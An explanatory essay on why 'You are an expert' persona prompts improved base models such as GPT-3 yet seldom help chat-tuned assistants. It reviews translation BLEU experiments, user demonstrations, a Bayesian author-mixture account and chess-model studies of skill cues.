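# Why expert-persona prompting helped base models but seldom helps chat-tuned assistants

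## Base models, chat-tuned assistants and the expert prompt

Expert-persona prompting means adding words to a language model's prompt that attribute the answer to an expert, most often "You are an expert in X" before the question. The practice began with the first users of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They shared techniques on blogs and social media, and reported that a prompt built around a skilled person produced better text. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) gave a rationale for the idea and tested it in a small translation experiment. The advice reached a much wider public after the release of ChatGPT. For example, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that included the formula "Act as a {role}".

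Controlled tests have since given the practice little support. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found none that did significantly better than no role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had somewhat more favorable results. Across nine models and 27 tasks, expert prompts mostly either raised the score or made no significant difference, though they lowered it on some tasks. It is therefore fair to say that expert prompts seldom help, but too strong to say they never do. Every model in both studies had gone through a further stage of training that the original GPT-3 had not. That training may have made the expert prompt redundant, the early evidence may have been weaker than it looked, or both may be partly true.

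### What a base model does with a question

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). It predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and repeating this step produces a whole passage (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The model gives a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) to each possible token xₜ, and training lowers the average loss, −log p, over the tokens that actually came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. A base model has had only this training, on a vast store of web pages, books and articles.

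A base model's training objective does not reward helpful answers. The model learns what text tends to follow other text, and a question on a web page may be followed by an answer, another quiz question, or a complaint that somebody has asked it before. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well write more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random web page.

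A base model that fails to answer a question may still know the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models knew the fact but produced different kinds of document around it.

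The user of a base model has to write the beginning of a page that continues with the right answer. Reynolds and McDonell say a good prompt should fit the continuation the user wants and also be inconsistent with those the user doesn't want. This is easier than it was in 2021 because, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mixture of training data.

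### How chat tuning produces an assistant

A base model can serve as a crude assistant without chat tuning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to format the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, put the request in the user's part, and let the model complete the assistant's part. One early prompt of this kind opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. Chat tuning builds this arrangement into the model's parameters, so nobody has to supply the sample conversations.

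*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The researchers then continued GPT-3's training on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The model was still trained to predict text, but the text now consisted of requests followed by competent replies.

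Training on feedback came next. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. For a prompt x with a preferred output y₁ and a rejected output y₂, the reward model r learns to make

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

small, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers y₁ is one half; if they differ by 2 in its favour, the chance is about 88%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to adjust the tuned GPT-3 so that its outputs earned a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The contractors preferred the result to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a handful of well-chosen examples in front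 of the request.

A chat-tuned model (much of the literature calls it "instruction-tuned") is a base model with this extra training. By default it speaks as a helpful character, the assistant persona. Researchers disagree about how much chat tuning adds beyond this character. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. Lambert broadly agrees but rejects the idea that tuning changes only the model's manner. Developers now also run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and scores on reasoning tests go up.

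### The expert prompt in its several forms

Chat-tuned models receive their input in a fixed layout, with labelled slots for the user's message and the model's reply. Most also have a slot at the top for a system prompt, which a product's developer writes and which governs the whole conversation. Zheng and colleagues cite "You are a helpful assistant", part of ChatGPT's default system prompt, as an example. According to RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, every stage of training after the first relies on this layout. An expert prompt can go in either the system prompt or the user's message.

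Suppose somebody wants to know about bread. The bare question is

> Why does bread go stale faster in a refrigerator than on the counter?

With an expert persona it becomes

> You are an expert in food chemistry. Why does bread go stale faster in a refrigerator than on the counter?

The same question can also be part of a passage that breaks off just as an expert is about to answer:

> The students had one question left for Dr Amsel, who had studied the chemistry of starch for thirty years. Why does bread go stale faster in a refrigerator than on the counter? She put down her chalk and explained that

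For a chat-tuned model the "You are an expert" wording is natural. The word "you" has something to refer to, namely the assistant whose reply comes next, and tuning has rewarded outputs that comply with what the earlier slots contain. In the text that trained GPT-3, the same words had no such role. Lecture notes from Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* make the general point that examples of crisply following instructions are rare on the Internet. A page that tells its reader "You are an expert in food chemistry" might be the rules of a role-playing game or the set-up of an exam paper, and in the exam paper the next line could easily be part (b). (Base models trained on recent web text have presumably seen a good deal more of this wording, because guides like the Reddit one are now part of the web.)

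Novels, interviews and popular science books contain many passages like the one about Dr Amsel, and an explanation almost always follows the words "explained that". Reynolds and McDonell wrote their prompts this way. Their translation prompt gave a French phrase, then the words "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". Another prompt told a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question and simulates that person. In their printed example, the question was how to align artificial general intelligence with human interests, and the expert was Elon Musk. Who counts as the expert in such a prompt depends on what would be plausible in the story.

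The idea behind these prompts is simulator theory, the view that a language model is best understood as a simulator of the authors and characters its text implies. Marks and colleagues extend this view to assistants. In their account, a base model can produce many characters, and chat tuning selects and refines one of them.

### What the tests measure

Researchers classify prompts by the number of solved examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt has none, only the question or a description of the task. A one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several, such as ten French sentences with their English translations, before the sentence to translate. Examples help a base model in some of the same ways as a well-built passage, because after ten translated pairs the likely continuation is an eleventh. Expert prompts are usually zero-shot, and any improvement they produce in a base model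 could come from the expert persona or simply from making the task clear.

Most tests on chat-tuned models use multiple-choice questions, most often from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option questions on subjects from law to physics. Accuracy is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, and random guessing yields about 25%. Zheng and colleagues used 2,410 questions from 26 MMLU subjects and instructed most of their models to reply with only the option number. At around 70% accuracy, the sampling error on a test that size is a little under one percentage point, so very small gains are hard to distinguish from chance.

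The multiple-choice format has an answer key, so it is clear whether an answer is correct, but it leaves the model no room to work through the problem. Reynolds and McDonell observed that GPT-3 barely beat guessing on some sections of MMLU, and suspected this was partly because it had to commit to an answer with its first token. If an expert prompt helps by drawing out longer reasoning, a test that permits only a number won't show that benefit.

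Translation has no single right answer, so testers need a measure of closeness. BLEU compares the machine's output with a human reference translation by counting the runs of words they share. For each length n from one to four, pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and falls below 1 as the output gets shorter. Testers usually multiply the result by 100.

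If the reference is "the meeting starts at nine tomorrow" and the output is "the meeting begins at nine tomorrow", five of the six single words match, three of the five pairs, one of the four triples and none of the three four-word sequences. The sentence on its own therefore scores zero, though the translation is faultless. Testers avoid this by pooling the counts over thousands of sentences, but BLEU still measures overlap with one wording. It also gives a single figure for the whole test set. A model that sometimes writes another French sentence instead of translating gets a lower score, and you can't tell from the score alone whether the model did that or always translated, but clumsily.

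Accuracy and BLEU both compare an output with a reference answer. Another approach is to have a judge rate the output, and the contractors' preferences for InstructGPT were ratings of this kind. The same prompt can raise one kind of score and lower the other. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested expert personas on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks scored by a language model. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, long personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information from text.

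One of Hu and colleagues' examples shows how a persona can raise a score. The task was to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a quarterly report. Without a persona, the model wrote a short, serviceable note that scored 7 out of 10. With a writing persona, it added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points for comment, and scored 9. On science questions, too, Hu and colleagues credit the persona's gain to a more structured format that suited the judge, and say that it added no new facts. Some of the early enthusiasm about GPT-3 also concerned the quality of its writing. Reynolds and McDonell, for example, list an exploration by Arram Sabeti of how the context in a prompt affects it.

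## What the GPT-3 experiments on expert framing measured

Reynolds and McDonell wrote their 2021 paper to dispute the claim that GPT-3 learns a task from a handful of solved examples in its prompt, and they used the expert translator as one piece of evidence. OpenAI's researchers had interpreted GPT-3 this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. The scores seemed to support them, since they rose with the number of examples, and with no examples GPT-3 often got less than half of its many-example score.

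Reynolds and McDonell thought the examples did something else. A few French sentences with their English translations can't teach anybody French. A model that translates well after reading them must already have the vocabulary and grammar of both languages in its parameters, so the examples mainly make it clear that a translation comes next. They called this task location, which means showing a model which of the tasks it can already do is wanted, without teaching it anything. If they were right, a prompt with no examples should do about as well as one with several, provided that it made the task equally clear. (They did allow that examples are sometimes the best way to convey a task, for instance when the output needs an unusual format.)

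### Why a plain request can fail

A base model's training text comes from many writers. Reynolds and McDonell compared GPT-3 to a "superposition of authors" because its predictions cover all the ways a person might continue a prompt. If the prompt is ambiguous, those continuations can be incompatible, as if written by people with different documents in mind.

Reynolds and McDonell's example is the line "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3 failed most often by writing another French sentence, which is a reasonable prediction because a passage for translation often has more than one sentence. Starting a new line after the French makes English more likely, but a passage can have several lines. Changing the request to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps further, and so do quotation marks around the sentence, although a French passage can also contain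 quotation marks. Their most reliable solution was a layout in which any reasonable continuation has to be a translation. One example used the plain labels "French:" and "English:", and the other used the sentence about the masterful French translator.

In this part of the argument, the translator prompt works because of its syntax. Little can follow "translates the phrase into English:" except English, whether or not the prompt calls the translator masterful.

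They made a separate case for naming a character. They suggested that a user who wants a certain kind of answer to a moral question could put it to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand instead of listing the criteria for a good answer. Such a name brings in biases and assumptions that might take paragraphs to describe. They also recommended staging a discussion as one between a teacher and a student. If a user only asked GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes, it might produce a comic dialogue in which it always says the user is wrong and gets more and more exasperated. The role of teacher already implies the qualities the user wants, and the model is more likely to stay in that role.

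People who advise adding an expert to every prompt rely on this second effect, in which the prompt implies that a translation follows and that the translator is good. If the gain comes only from clarity, any other clear prompt would work equally well, and an expert prompt would not help a model that already understood the request.

The "Expert Generator" prompt also relied on a character, but the paper doesn't test it. Reynolds and McDonell wrote the frame of a story and left gaps, which GPT-3 filled, including the expert's name, Elon Musk. The narrator is surprised, having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist, so fame may count for more than knowledge when the model picks the expert. The printed example ends as the narrator asks Musk the question, so there is no answer to judge.

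### The French-to-English test

Reynolds and McDonell tested only one task because they had limited time and money. They used two GPT-3 models, Babbage and the larger Curie, to translate French into English, and scored the output with BLEU on a standard dataset from a 2014 translation workshop.

The baseline was an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's own prompts. With no examples, OpenAI had used a question, "Q: What is the English translation of", followed by the French sentence and then "A:". With one or more examples, it had instead put an equals sign between each sentence and its translation. Because the layout changed when the first example was added, some of the improvement that OpenAI's researchers credited to that example may have come from dropping the question format.

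Reynolds and McDonell then tried two prompts of their own. The plain one consisted of "French:", the sentence, and "English:" on the next line. The expert prompt was the one about the masterful translator, always without examples. They got these BLEU scores:

| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompts, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompts, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
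| OpenAI's prompts, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" / "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" / "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" / "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The expert prompt scores 10.6 points higher than the quiz question on Babbage and 14.2 points higher on Curie. It also beats OpenAI's layout with ten examples, by 1.4 points on Babbage and 5.0 on Curie. A reader who saw only these comparisons would conclude that GPT-3 translates much better when it writes as a master translator.

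The plain prompt, which uses only two labels and two colons and mentions no translator, accounts for most of the gain. On Babbage, the smaller model, it beats the quiz question by 7.6 points, and the expert prompt adds another 3.0, so the plain prompt provides about 70% of the improvement. On Curie, it beats the quiz question by 14.6 points, and the expert prompt scores 0.4 points lower than the plain prompt.

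The effect of adding examples to the plain prompt also supports task location. One example lowered the score by 5.5 points on Babbage and 5.7 on Curie. Reynolds and McDonell found from the outputs that GPT-3 was treating the example as part of the same story as the next sentence, so content from the example appeared in the translation. With ten examples, the score was about the same as with none. If examples taught the model to translate, one should have helped a little and ten should have helped a lot.

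Reynolds and McDonell also claim more broadly that prompts without examples can match or exceed prompts with them, but no prompt in the table reaches the scores OpenAI had published for prompts with 64 examples. Those scores were 36.4 for the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and 38.3 for the version with 13 billion. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run 64 examples because of limits on OpenAI's service, and when they tried to reproduce OpenAI's results with one example, their scores were 7 to 10 points lower. They suggested that OpenAI might have changed the service since, or used settings it hadn't disclosed.

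They also had to guess which published model corresponded to which product, and they probably guessed wrong when they matched Babbage with the 6.7-billion-parameter model and Curie with the 13-billion one. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, later compared the products' scores on several standard tests with OpenAI's published results. Babbage's scores were closest to those of a 1.3-billion model, and Curie's to those of the 6.7-billion one. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending for a passage, Curie scored 68.5%, against a published 67.4% for the 6.7-billion model and 70.9% for the 13-billion one. In the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a user of OpenAI's service quoted the company's index, which lists Curie at 6.7 billion and Babbage at one billion.

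With that correction, the right published scores for Curie are 31.6 with one example and 36.4 with 64 examples. The expert prompt scored 32.9, between the two, which is respectable for a prompt with no examples. The correction doesn't affect the comparison between the expert and plain prompts, because Reynolds and McDonell ran both on the same models.

### Translations that GPT-3 never attempted

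According to Reynolds and McDonell, the quiz question did so badly because its failures were often "catastrophic". In these cases GPT-3 didn't attempt a translation at all. Sometimes it wrote another sentence in French, and sometimes it produced blanks or underscores, as if for a student to fill in. The quiz layout makes the blanks understandable, because text that begins with "Q:" and ends with "A:" could be a worksheet. For another task, which tested what pronouns refer to, OpenAI's researchers had put the heading "Final Exam with Answer Key" above the question, which makes a blank much less likely.

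Failures like these could produce the whole gap between the quiz question and the plain prompt, and the BLEU formula shows how. Suppose that a share f of the model's output consists of real translations and the rest matches nothing in the references. Each of BLEU's four pₙ values is then f times what it would be if the model had translated everything, and so is the fourth root of their product. If the output is equally long in both cases,

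BLEU(observed) = f × BLEU(every sentence attempted)

Curie scored 18.7 with the quiz question and 33.3 with the plain prompt, a ratio of about 0.56. Curie could therefore have translated equally well under both prompts if about 44% of its output with the quiz question was something other than a translation. The same calculation gives 32% for Babbage. The real rates would have to be a little higher, because a stray French sentence shares some names and numbers with the English reference, so it still earns some score.

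Reynolds and McDonell didn't publish a count of the failures, so readers can't tell from their paper whether the rates were really this high. They predicted that without the catastrophic failures, the scores with no examples and with 64 examples would be much closer and perhaps the same, but they left the test to others. They also recommended that researchers report every score both with and without such failures. If they had reported both for the expert prompt, readers could tell whether the "masterful translator" wording made the model write better English or only made it write English more often.

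### What a test of the expert would have needed

The expert prompt differs from the plain one in several ways at once. It is a full sentence instead of a pair of labels, it describes the French as a single phrase, it mentions a translator, and it praises the translator twice, with "masterful" and "flawlessly". Any of these could be behind the 3.0 points on Babbage. To find out, Reynolds and McDonell would have had to change the praise and leave everything else alone:

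> The French translator translates the phrase into English:

> The careless French student clumsily translates the phrase into English:

If GPT-3 matches the quality of its translation to the translator described in the prompt, the careless student should score well below the master, and the translator described without adjectives should score in between. If the description only identifies the task, all three should score about the same. A poor translator is the most informative control because the prompt would identify the task just as clearly but imply a bad translation.

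The paper doesn't report error bars or how many sentences the models translated. On a test set of a few thousand sentences, a difference of 3 BLEU points is usually too large to be chance, so the gain on Babbage may well be real. The 0.4-point difference on Curie could easily be chance, so it is safest to treat it as a tie. Even a real gain on Babbage wouldn't show that mentioning the translator's skill caused it. A weaker model may be more likely to lose track of the task, and a full sentence may keep it on track better than two labels do.

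Curie may have had no room to improve. Adding ten examples to the plain prompt raised its score by only 0.1, which suggests that the prompt already drew out nearly all of Curie's ability, and a prompt describing a master translator can't add vocabulary that the model lacks. OpenAI's published score of 36.4 with 64 examples implies that some room was left, though Reynolds and McDonell never got close to OpenAI's figures with any prompt. If Curie had no room to improve, expert prompts could only stop the model from translating worse than it is able to on such a task, and a clear prompt might already have done that.

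A second task would have helped as well, preferably one in which experts and amateurs give different answers. The French-to-English test has little to do with the experts people usually put in prompts, such as doctors and lawyers, who are valued for knowing things other people don't. A web page where somebody asks a medical question may well continue with a wrong answer from a stranger, so a cue about the author could matter a great deal there. Reynolds and McDonell reported that most of OpenAI's worst prompts without examples, particularly those for question answering, had the same problem as the quiz question, and that simple formatting changes could easily improve many of them. They gave no scores for this, and the changes they described made the prompts more like natural writing, which can be done without mentioning an expert.

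### The reports from GPT-3's first users

Much of the enthusiasm for careful framing came from people who published what GPT-3 wrote for them. Of these reports, Arram Sabeti's *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) is the most useful for judging the expert prompt, because Sabeti changed only one line between prompts. Every prompt ended with the same invented title, "They Come From The Earth", and the same invented author, John Vickersonik. The line above them introduced the text as an award-winning story in one version and simply as a short story in another. A third version was in the voice of an amateur who hoped readers would "plz enjoy" the story, and the last said the story came from a particular source.

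Sabeti expected quality to fall in that order, and published the first five stories that each one produced. In his judgment, the results matched this prediction. A story from the award-winning group described a crowd watching a ship "like pilgrims at an altar", while in one from the last group "the children ran home to tell their parents what they had found". The last group also had more spelling and grammatical errors.

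Sabeti's test improves on the translation test by including prompts that imply a mediocre author. The task also stays nearly constant, since each prompt introduces a short story. Sabeti excluded four of his 24 outputs because they were something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. The remaining 20 should reflect the implied author more than the clarity of the request.

There are no scores. Sabeti was the only judge, he knew which prompt each story came from, and he had already decided which should be best. Five stories per prompt is also very few when the stories vary this much. One opening from the award-winning-writer prompt has three monsters coming out of a hole under a barn, with a voice like "gravel being rubbed together", and it isn't obviously better than the neutral prompt's story about a tired truck driver. Blind ratings of a few hundred stories would have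 settled the matter with little effort. Even then, the test would measure the quality of prose, which is weak evidence about whether an imagined chemist would get more chemistry right.

Reynolds and McDonell list several other reports. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had published the most comprehensive survey of what GPT-3 could do, including fiction, poetry, parodies and chores such as cleaning up text from PDFs. Zachary Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid had used dialogues to lead GPT-3 through mathematics problems step by step. By Reynolds and McDonell's account, these were all demonstrations, and a human guided the model in the mathematical ones. Any improvement could have come from the steps or the human's help, so the dialogues don't isolate the effect of a character's expertise.

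Mistakes in an unscored demonstration can go unnoticed. To show the benefit of reasoning in steps, Reynolds and McDonell printed GPT-3's solution for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x*x. After the words "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", GPT-3 answered 27. The correct answer is 81, because f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. The paper doesn't mention the mistake.

Users also collected their examples according to a principle stated by Sabeti, that when GPT-3 fails at a task, this proves only that the prompt didn't work, and the model might still succeed with another one. The principle is sound for finding out what a model can do, since a single success is enough to show an ability, but it is a poor way to find out whether a kind of prompt helps on average. Anyone who follows it will keep rewriting the prompt until the output is good and then publish the version that worked. They have no reason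 to post the failures, which include expert prompts that did nothing.

Of these reports, only the translation test scores an expert prompt. In its fair comparison, the expert prompt gained 3.0 BLEU points on Babbage and lost 0.4 on Curie. Both results come from a single wording and from models much smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had impressed people. The evidence that *clear* prompts helped base models is much stronger, with gains of 7.6 and 14.6 points from a prompt that has no expert in it. Sabeti's stories make it plausible that the implied author matters too, and later experiments tested this by changing the cue about the author while keeping the task the same.

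## How a cue about the author changes a base model's answers

Arram Sabeti judged that GPT-3's stories got worse as the prompt implied a worse writer. A base model's training doesn't reward good writing over bad, so a difference like that would have to come from prediction. Some of the writers of its training text were better informed and more careful than others, and a prompt seldom makes clear which kind of person is writing. An author cue is anything in the prompt that gives information about who wrote the text, such as a name, a website or a skill rating, and so makes some writers more likely than others.

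### The author mixture

The idea has a simple mathematical form:

P(answer | question, cue) = Σₐ P(a | question, cue) × P(answer | question, a)

The sum runs over the possible authors a. Each author has some chance of giving the answer, and the model's prediction is the average of those chances, weighted by how well each author fits the prompt. This account of a prediction is called the author mixture.

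The factor P(answer | question, a) is the chance that author a would write this answer to this question. For the correct answer, it is high if a is an expert and low if a is guessing. The cue doesn't appear in this factor because the formula assumes that a cue matters only for what it reveals about the author. This is a simplification, since a cue can also clarify the task, as the word "translator" did in the GPT-3 translation test.

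The other factor, P(a | question, cue), is the weight on author a, meaning the probability that a is the one writing, given everything in the prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, breaks it down further:

P(a | question, cue) ∝ P(a | question) × P(cue | question, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the weights still need rescaling to add up to 1. The formula multiplies the probability of author a before the cue by how often such an author's text comes with such a cue. If the words "Professor of Chemistry" appear above experts' answers far more often than above other people's, they will raise the experts' weight a lot.

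The formula describes how a good predictor of mixed text should behave, whatever happens inside it, so a network can make predictions of this form without containing a list of authors. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of average for text from artificial grammars, with the hidden grammar in place of the author.

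An example with invented numbers shows how much a cue could change a base model's answers. Suppose three kinds of author might be answering a question. Experts are right 90% of the time, average authors 60% and careless authors 30%. Most people who answer such questions are not experts, so the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Then a cue appears that is eight times as common among experts as among average authors, and half as common among careless authors as among average ones.

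| Author | Chance of being right | Weight without the cue | Cue multiplies it by | Product | Weight with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 0.1 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.516 |
| Average | 60% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.387 |
| Careless | 30% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.097 |

The products add up to 1.55, and dividing each by 1.55 gives the last column. Without the cue, the chance of a right answer is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54. With it, the chance is 0.516 × 0.9 + 0.387 × 0.6 + 0.097 × 0.3, or about 0.73. This 19-point gain is large, even though nearly half the weight is still on non-experts. That much remains on them because experts were rare to begin with.

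These figures are the chance that an answer drawn at random from the model's predictions is right. Most multiple-choice tests instead count the most probable option as the model's answer, so the cue matters only if it changes which option that is. If the model already gives the right option a 54% probability, it gets the question right with or without the cue.

The cue can correct the model's answer to a question on which most people share the same wrong belief. Suppose experts give the right answer 90% of the time and a popular myth 5% of the time, average authors 30% and 60%, and careless authors 10% and 80%. With the original weights, the myth has a probability of about 0.61 and the truth 0.30, so the model gets the question wrong. The cue raises the truth to 0.59 and lowers the myth to 0.34, so the model gets it right. An author cue should therefore raise scores more on popular misconceptions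 than on questions that people get wrong in many different ways.

### What limits the effect of a cue

In a base model, the multipliers in the example come from the training text. A cue raises the weight of competent authors only if it tended to appear with competent writing in that text. Phrases like "leading expert" also appear in advertisements for dietary supplements, so they may help less than a detail such as a journal's name. A cue that is new to the model can work if its parts are familiar. Even an impressive-sounding cue will leave the weights unchanged if it appeared equally often with good and bad answers.

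No cue can add knowledge that the network lacks. In the example, a perfect cue would put all the weight on the expert and give a 90% chance of a right answer, and no prompt of this kind could raise it further. That 90% is the accuracy of the network's imitation of an expert. If the network never learned a fact, it will answer in an expert's vocabulary but give a wrong number.

The rest of the prompt also contains evidence about the author. If a question is phrased the way specialists phrase it, the weights might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 before any cue. The chance of a right answer is then 72%, and the same cue raises it by 15 points instead of 19. If the weights are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the cue adds only 3 points. Five correctly solved examples before a question should have a similar effect, so a cue may add little in a test that includes them.

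### Whether networks estimate who is writing

The author mixture would be of little use if base models did not estimate who might be writing. Researchers have looked for this estimate with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact about a text from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes the text.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. They then used 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 authors to train and test probes that name the author from the activations at the hundredth token or earlier. Probes on the later layers identified the author of every test article. So a network that has learned only to predict text can hold enough information to tell 13 journalists apart after a few sentences. But probing doesn't show whether the network uses that information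 to predict the next word. Testing that requires changing the network's estimate of the author and seeing how the output changes.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did this for chess, where a player's skill is measured by an Elo rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. He had the players' ratings for 16 million human games on the website Lichess. He trained two small GPT models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written record of each game. The records were plain lists of moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", so the models were given neither the ratings nor the rules. Both learned to play. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, which has a rating of roughly 1300.

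A model that predicts human moves has a reason to estimate the players' skill, since a strong player and a weak one will often move differently in the same position. Karvonen trained a probe to classify the player with the white pieces as rated below 1550 or above 2050, from activations between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model. The same kind of probe on a model with random weights was right about 70% of the time, so a good part of the apparent success comes cheaply. Still, the difference of about 20 points must come from something the model learned. (He first tried to predict the exact rating, but most of the players fell between 1550 and 1900, which made even a probe on random weights look respectable.)

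He then altered the estimate. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The result is a skill vector, a direction in the activations that separates strong play from weak play. Adding it to the activations should make the model predict the moves of better players, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Karvonen's models then played 5,000 games against Stockfish under each condition, starting either from the normal position or from a position that 20 random moves had produced. These were the percentages of games won:

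| Model and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Larger model, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| Smaller model, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Subtracting the vector made the models play like much weaker players, although more than 98% of their moves were still legal. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector helped by only 3 to 5 points. Karvonen suggests this is because the average game in the training data was played at a rating of 1690, above the models' own level. The models were already predicting better moves than they could work out, so raising their estimate of skill could bring out little more ability. The result illustrates the limit on knowledge, since changing the estimate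 can hide most of a model's ability but can't add to it.

In the games with random openings, nobody told the models that the players were weak, but twenty random moves look like the work of terrible players, so a good predictor should expect terrible moves to follow. Karvonen offers this as a possible explanation for the collapse in win rates. Adding the skill vector raised the larger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, so the model was already capable of playing better. The rate stayed well short of 69.6%, perhaps because some of the random positions were already too bad for the model to recover, even with a higher estimate of the players' skill.

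Karvonen changed the model's internal estimate of skill by editing its activations, which a user with only a prompt can't do. His result shows that this estimate can control how well a model performs, but not whether words in a prompt can change the estimate.

### Stated ratings in chess

Chess offers a direct test of this, because many game records begin with a header that gives the players' names and ratings. In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) further trained a base model of about 3 billion parameters on chess books, blogs, forum posts and game records with the headers left in. Most of the Lichess players had ratings between 1000 and 2000, 245 professionals had ratings between 2000 and 2800, and chess programs had ratings up to 3700. The ratings in these records were a reliable cue to how well the players played.

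For the test, they stated a rating and had the model choose the next move in a game. They scored each legal move by how often it had led to a win in real games, on a scale where random moves score about 50. If the model used the rating, the score should have risen with it. It stayed flat:

| Stated rating | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 |

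Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the differences between the scores could be noise. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned one average way of playing for all ratings, and that their training didn't put enough emphasis on the headers.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a cue works whenever it went with competence in the training text. The moves so far are also evidence about the players, perhaps stronger evidence than the header, so a stated rating may add little once the model has inferred the level of play from them. Another possibility is that the score is too coarse to show an effect. A model that scores 59 where random play scores 50 is choosing fairly ordinary moves at every stated rating, and may be unable to play like a grandmaster. Even so, it should have played worse at a stated rating of 700, and it didn't. Most likely,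 this model never learned to connect the rating in the header with the quality of the moves, although at least one other language model does play worse when given a lower rating.

### Website names as cues

A web page's address is the most common label for its author. Readers expect different things from Wikipedia and from an anonymous message board, and a base model could learn the same expectations. But its training text usually comes without the address, so the model has to infer the source from the words alone.

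In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) restored the web addresses of training documents. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and they trained the model to predict only the text below that line. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work on text without them. This model averaged 56.7% on ten question-answering tasks when tested without addresses, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model that never had them and 50.3% for one that had them throughout training.

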